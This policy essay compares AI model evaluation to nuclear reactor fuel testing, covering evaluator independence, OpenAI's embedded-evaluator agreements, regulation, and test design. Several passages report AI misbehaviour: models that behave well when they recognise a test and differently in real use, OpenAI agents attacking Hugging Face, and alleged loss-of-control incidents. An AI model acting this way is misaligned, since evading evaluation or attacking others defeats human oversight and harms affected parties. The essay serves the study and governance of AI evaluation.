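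Its set-up was permissive because evaluators who leave every safeguard on can't find out what a model would do without them. Reactor engineers also test fuel until it fails, but they first put a small sample inside a strong container. AI evaluators need a similar container, a closed copy of the internet realistic enough to challenge the model. These environments are harder to build than the tests that run in them, so they are the best candidates for shared public investment.

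A second evaluator is useful only if it has separate facilities, because two contractors that rent the same test environment could fail together. After Halden closed, Jensen and colleagues similarly recommended testing centres on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain and the United States already have public AI evaluators, but the American one is too small to take over much of the work of Britain's AISI. Britain is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This would spread the benefits widely, but if those countries then decide not to build their own institutes, they will rely on a single government to keep paying, as Halden's members relied on Norway.

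### Skills, records and secret questions

Halden's instruments were easier to replace than the people who knew how to use them. CAISSI's difficulties suggest that the same is true of AI evaluators. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI. Some observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear political interference with its findings. Either way, losing three senior people would be serious for a division that Associated Press calls "tiny".

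By August the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had begun to ask why. Other evaluators can't learn from unpublished results or notice errors in them.

AI test results become less useful much faster than reactor data. TerraPower can use measurements from the 1980s because its new fuel closely resembles the old fuel. A test of last year's AI model is little evidence of what this year's can do. Evaluators still need the old records, and the old models themselves, to see how abilities change from one model to the next and to learn from past accidents. Laboratories have kept fuel pins from closed reactors and can still examine them, but most evaluators can retest a company's old model only if the company keeps it and gives them access.

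Halden's data became more useful as more organisations checked their computer codes against them, but sharing can spoil an AI test. If someone publishes the questions, developers may collect them with other web text and train their next model on the answers. The model will then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The NRC prefers applicants to hold back some fuel data for a similar reason.

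American agencies are trying to deal with this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that grades models on exclusive data. CAISSI has also worked with the company Scale AI on a test of chemistry risks for government agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). When test questions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are any good. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing their methods and letting a few trusted reviewers see the questions. Transluce's work at OpenAI is a review of this kind, though it covers a developer's tests rather than a government's.

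### Access on the developer's terms

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The agreements that followed in November offer less access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

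OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. It also has good reasons to protect its most sensitive systems from theft. But the employee who knows about a problem may not be on the approved list, and may not want the company to know they spoke to an evaluator.

The limits on subject matter may be more important. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that METR asked for a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to study internal incidents, but got one large training run. Transluce can't tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

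Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Their opinion calls for some caution because they are in dispute with OpenAI, but the restrictions they object to are real, and Apollo Research itself describes several of them.

Apollo Research did secure a valuable right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from a report, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If evaluators learn something from an employee and can't establish it independently, they need OpenAI to confirm it before they publish it. If OpenAI refuses, they can say so.

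Halden's private customers had no such protection when the reactor's owner falsified some of their results. An AI evaluator who receives only the records a developer selects could be misled in the same way, even if every calculation in the final report is correct. There is no evidence that OpenAI has misled evaluators this way, though Halden's customers also had no evidence of falsification until employees spoke up about twenty years later.

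Investigators found misconduct in Halden's private contracts but not in the joint programme. This suggests that AI developers shouldn't choose and pay whoever tests their products.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. It says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by developers or by companies they choose. That is an exaggeration, since AISI tests models with public money, but even AISI needs developers' cooperation to see a model before its release. The proposal would address how evaluators are funded, but access to models would need a law. The NRC, for instance, stations its own inspectors at American nuclear power stations, and the owners can't restrict them to a list of approved employees.

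Voluntary joint funding would give members little reason to pay extra, as it did at Halden. A compulsory fee on AI developers would avoid this problem, provided that a separate body chose which evaluators to hire.

### Who has to prove what

Reactor applicants have a strong reason to pay for tests, because the NRC expects them to prove their case before it approves a design. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for AI. In September 2026 leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent assessment of their safety controls. OpenAI cites this accord as one reason for its November agreements. But the government has not said how it will check compliance, and a company that withdraws would still be allowed to release its models.

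State law is beginning to go further. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company ignored its own safety procedures or kept poor records, but it doesn't necessarily show that the procedures are good enough, and it isn't permission to release a model. Companies will have released several more generations of models before the first audits take place.

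The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of these examples. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, which gives developers a legal reason to collect evidence. The European Commission can run its own evaluations and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so in practice the Commission has to find the problem.

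The Act is closer to nuclear licensing where it covers particular high-risk uses, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. Suppliers must show that such systems meet the rules before selling them, although many can do the assessment themselves. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Courts provide another remedy, usually after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, claiming that about 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". The state must now prove that claim, whereas a reactor company would have had to show that its reactor was safe before starting it.

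Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They don't say who would enforce this. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

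Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Texas congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. For Casar, better evaluation is irrelevant because no test result would justify building such a system.

If governments adopt rules like Amodei's, a shortage of evaluators will begin to affect AI developers the way a shortage of test reactors affects fuel companies. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will take four months, which is longer than the proposed wait. Regulators would have to let the deadline pass without the results, accept a shallower test, or make the developer wait longer. They would be under great commercial pressure not to delay the developer. It would be safer to expand evaluators' capacity before the rules take effect.

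### A nuclear-style hazard scale

Some American policy writers want to copy nuclear regulation more directly. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazards, with stricter safeguards at each level, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Federal agencies would write the scale within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, much as government inspectors do at nuclear plants.

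According to the document, some readers will doubt that the federal government can or should do this, but the country has handled dangerous technologies before and needs only the courage to do so again. That may address political doubts, but it doesn't resolve the technical difficulty. The Department of Energy can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they contain, but nobody has found a quantity that measures the danger of an AI model as directly.

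OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and, unlike METR's suite, doesn't run out of hard tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is difficult to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements that come from reasoning in steps. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

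A model's skill at predicting text also isn't a direct measure of whether it will obey instructions or help an attacker. Burnup has the same problem, to a lesser degree, as a measure of when fuel will crumble. A perplexity threshold might be a reasonable way to flag models that need closer examination, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

### Predicting behaviour from a test

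Unlike a steel sample, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of evaluation as one of the main weaknesses of outside testing. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that this awareness affects how models behave. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently in ordinary use, so more tests of the same kind might only make evaluators more confident in a wrong conclusion.

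Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying records of a model's real work, as Apollo Research plans to do at OpenAI, or by examining the model's internal workings, as Goodfire does. Both approaches need much deeper access than a conventional test does. This need is a stronger argument for independent access than anything in the history of test reactors.

Apollo Research also argues that evaluating only the finished model is too late. The OpenAI agents that attacked the software company Hugging Face in 2026 did so long before final checks for a public release would have taken place. A reactor is relatively harmless until it starts, so regulators can demand evidence before then. An AI model can do damage during training or while in use inside the company, so a rule that applies only at release would miss part of the danger.

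Nuclear engineers know enough about why fuel and steel age to justify, in some cases, extrapolating modestly beyond their data. AI researchers have no settled theory that would let them extrapolate in this way to a more capable model. AISI said in a November 2026 letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

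An AI developer could borrow TerraPower's idea of intermediate inspections by increasing a model's abilities in small steps, testing the model after each one, and stopping if the results differ from the developer's predictions. Inspectors can keep up with nuclear fuel because it ages slowly, but evaluators might need weeks to examine a model that its developer could improve again within days.
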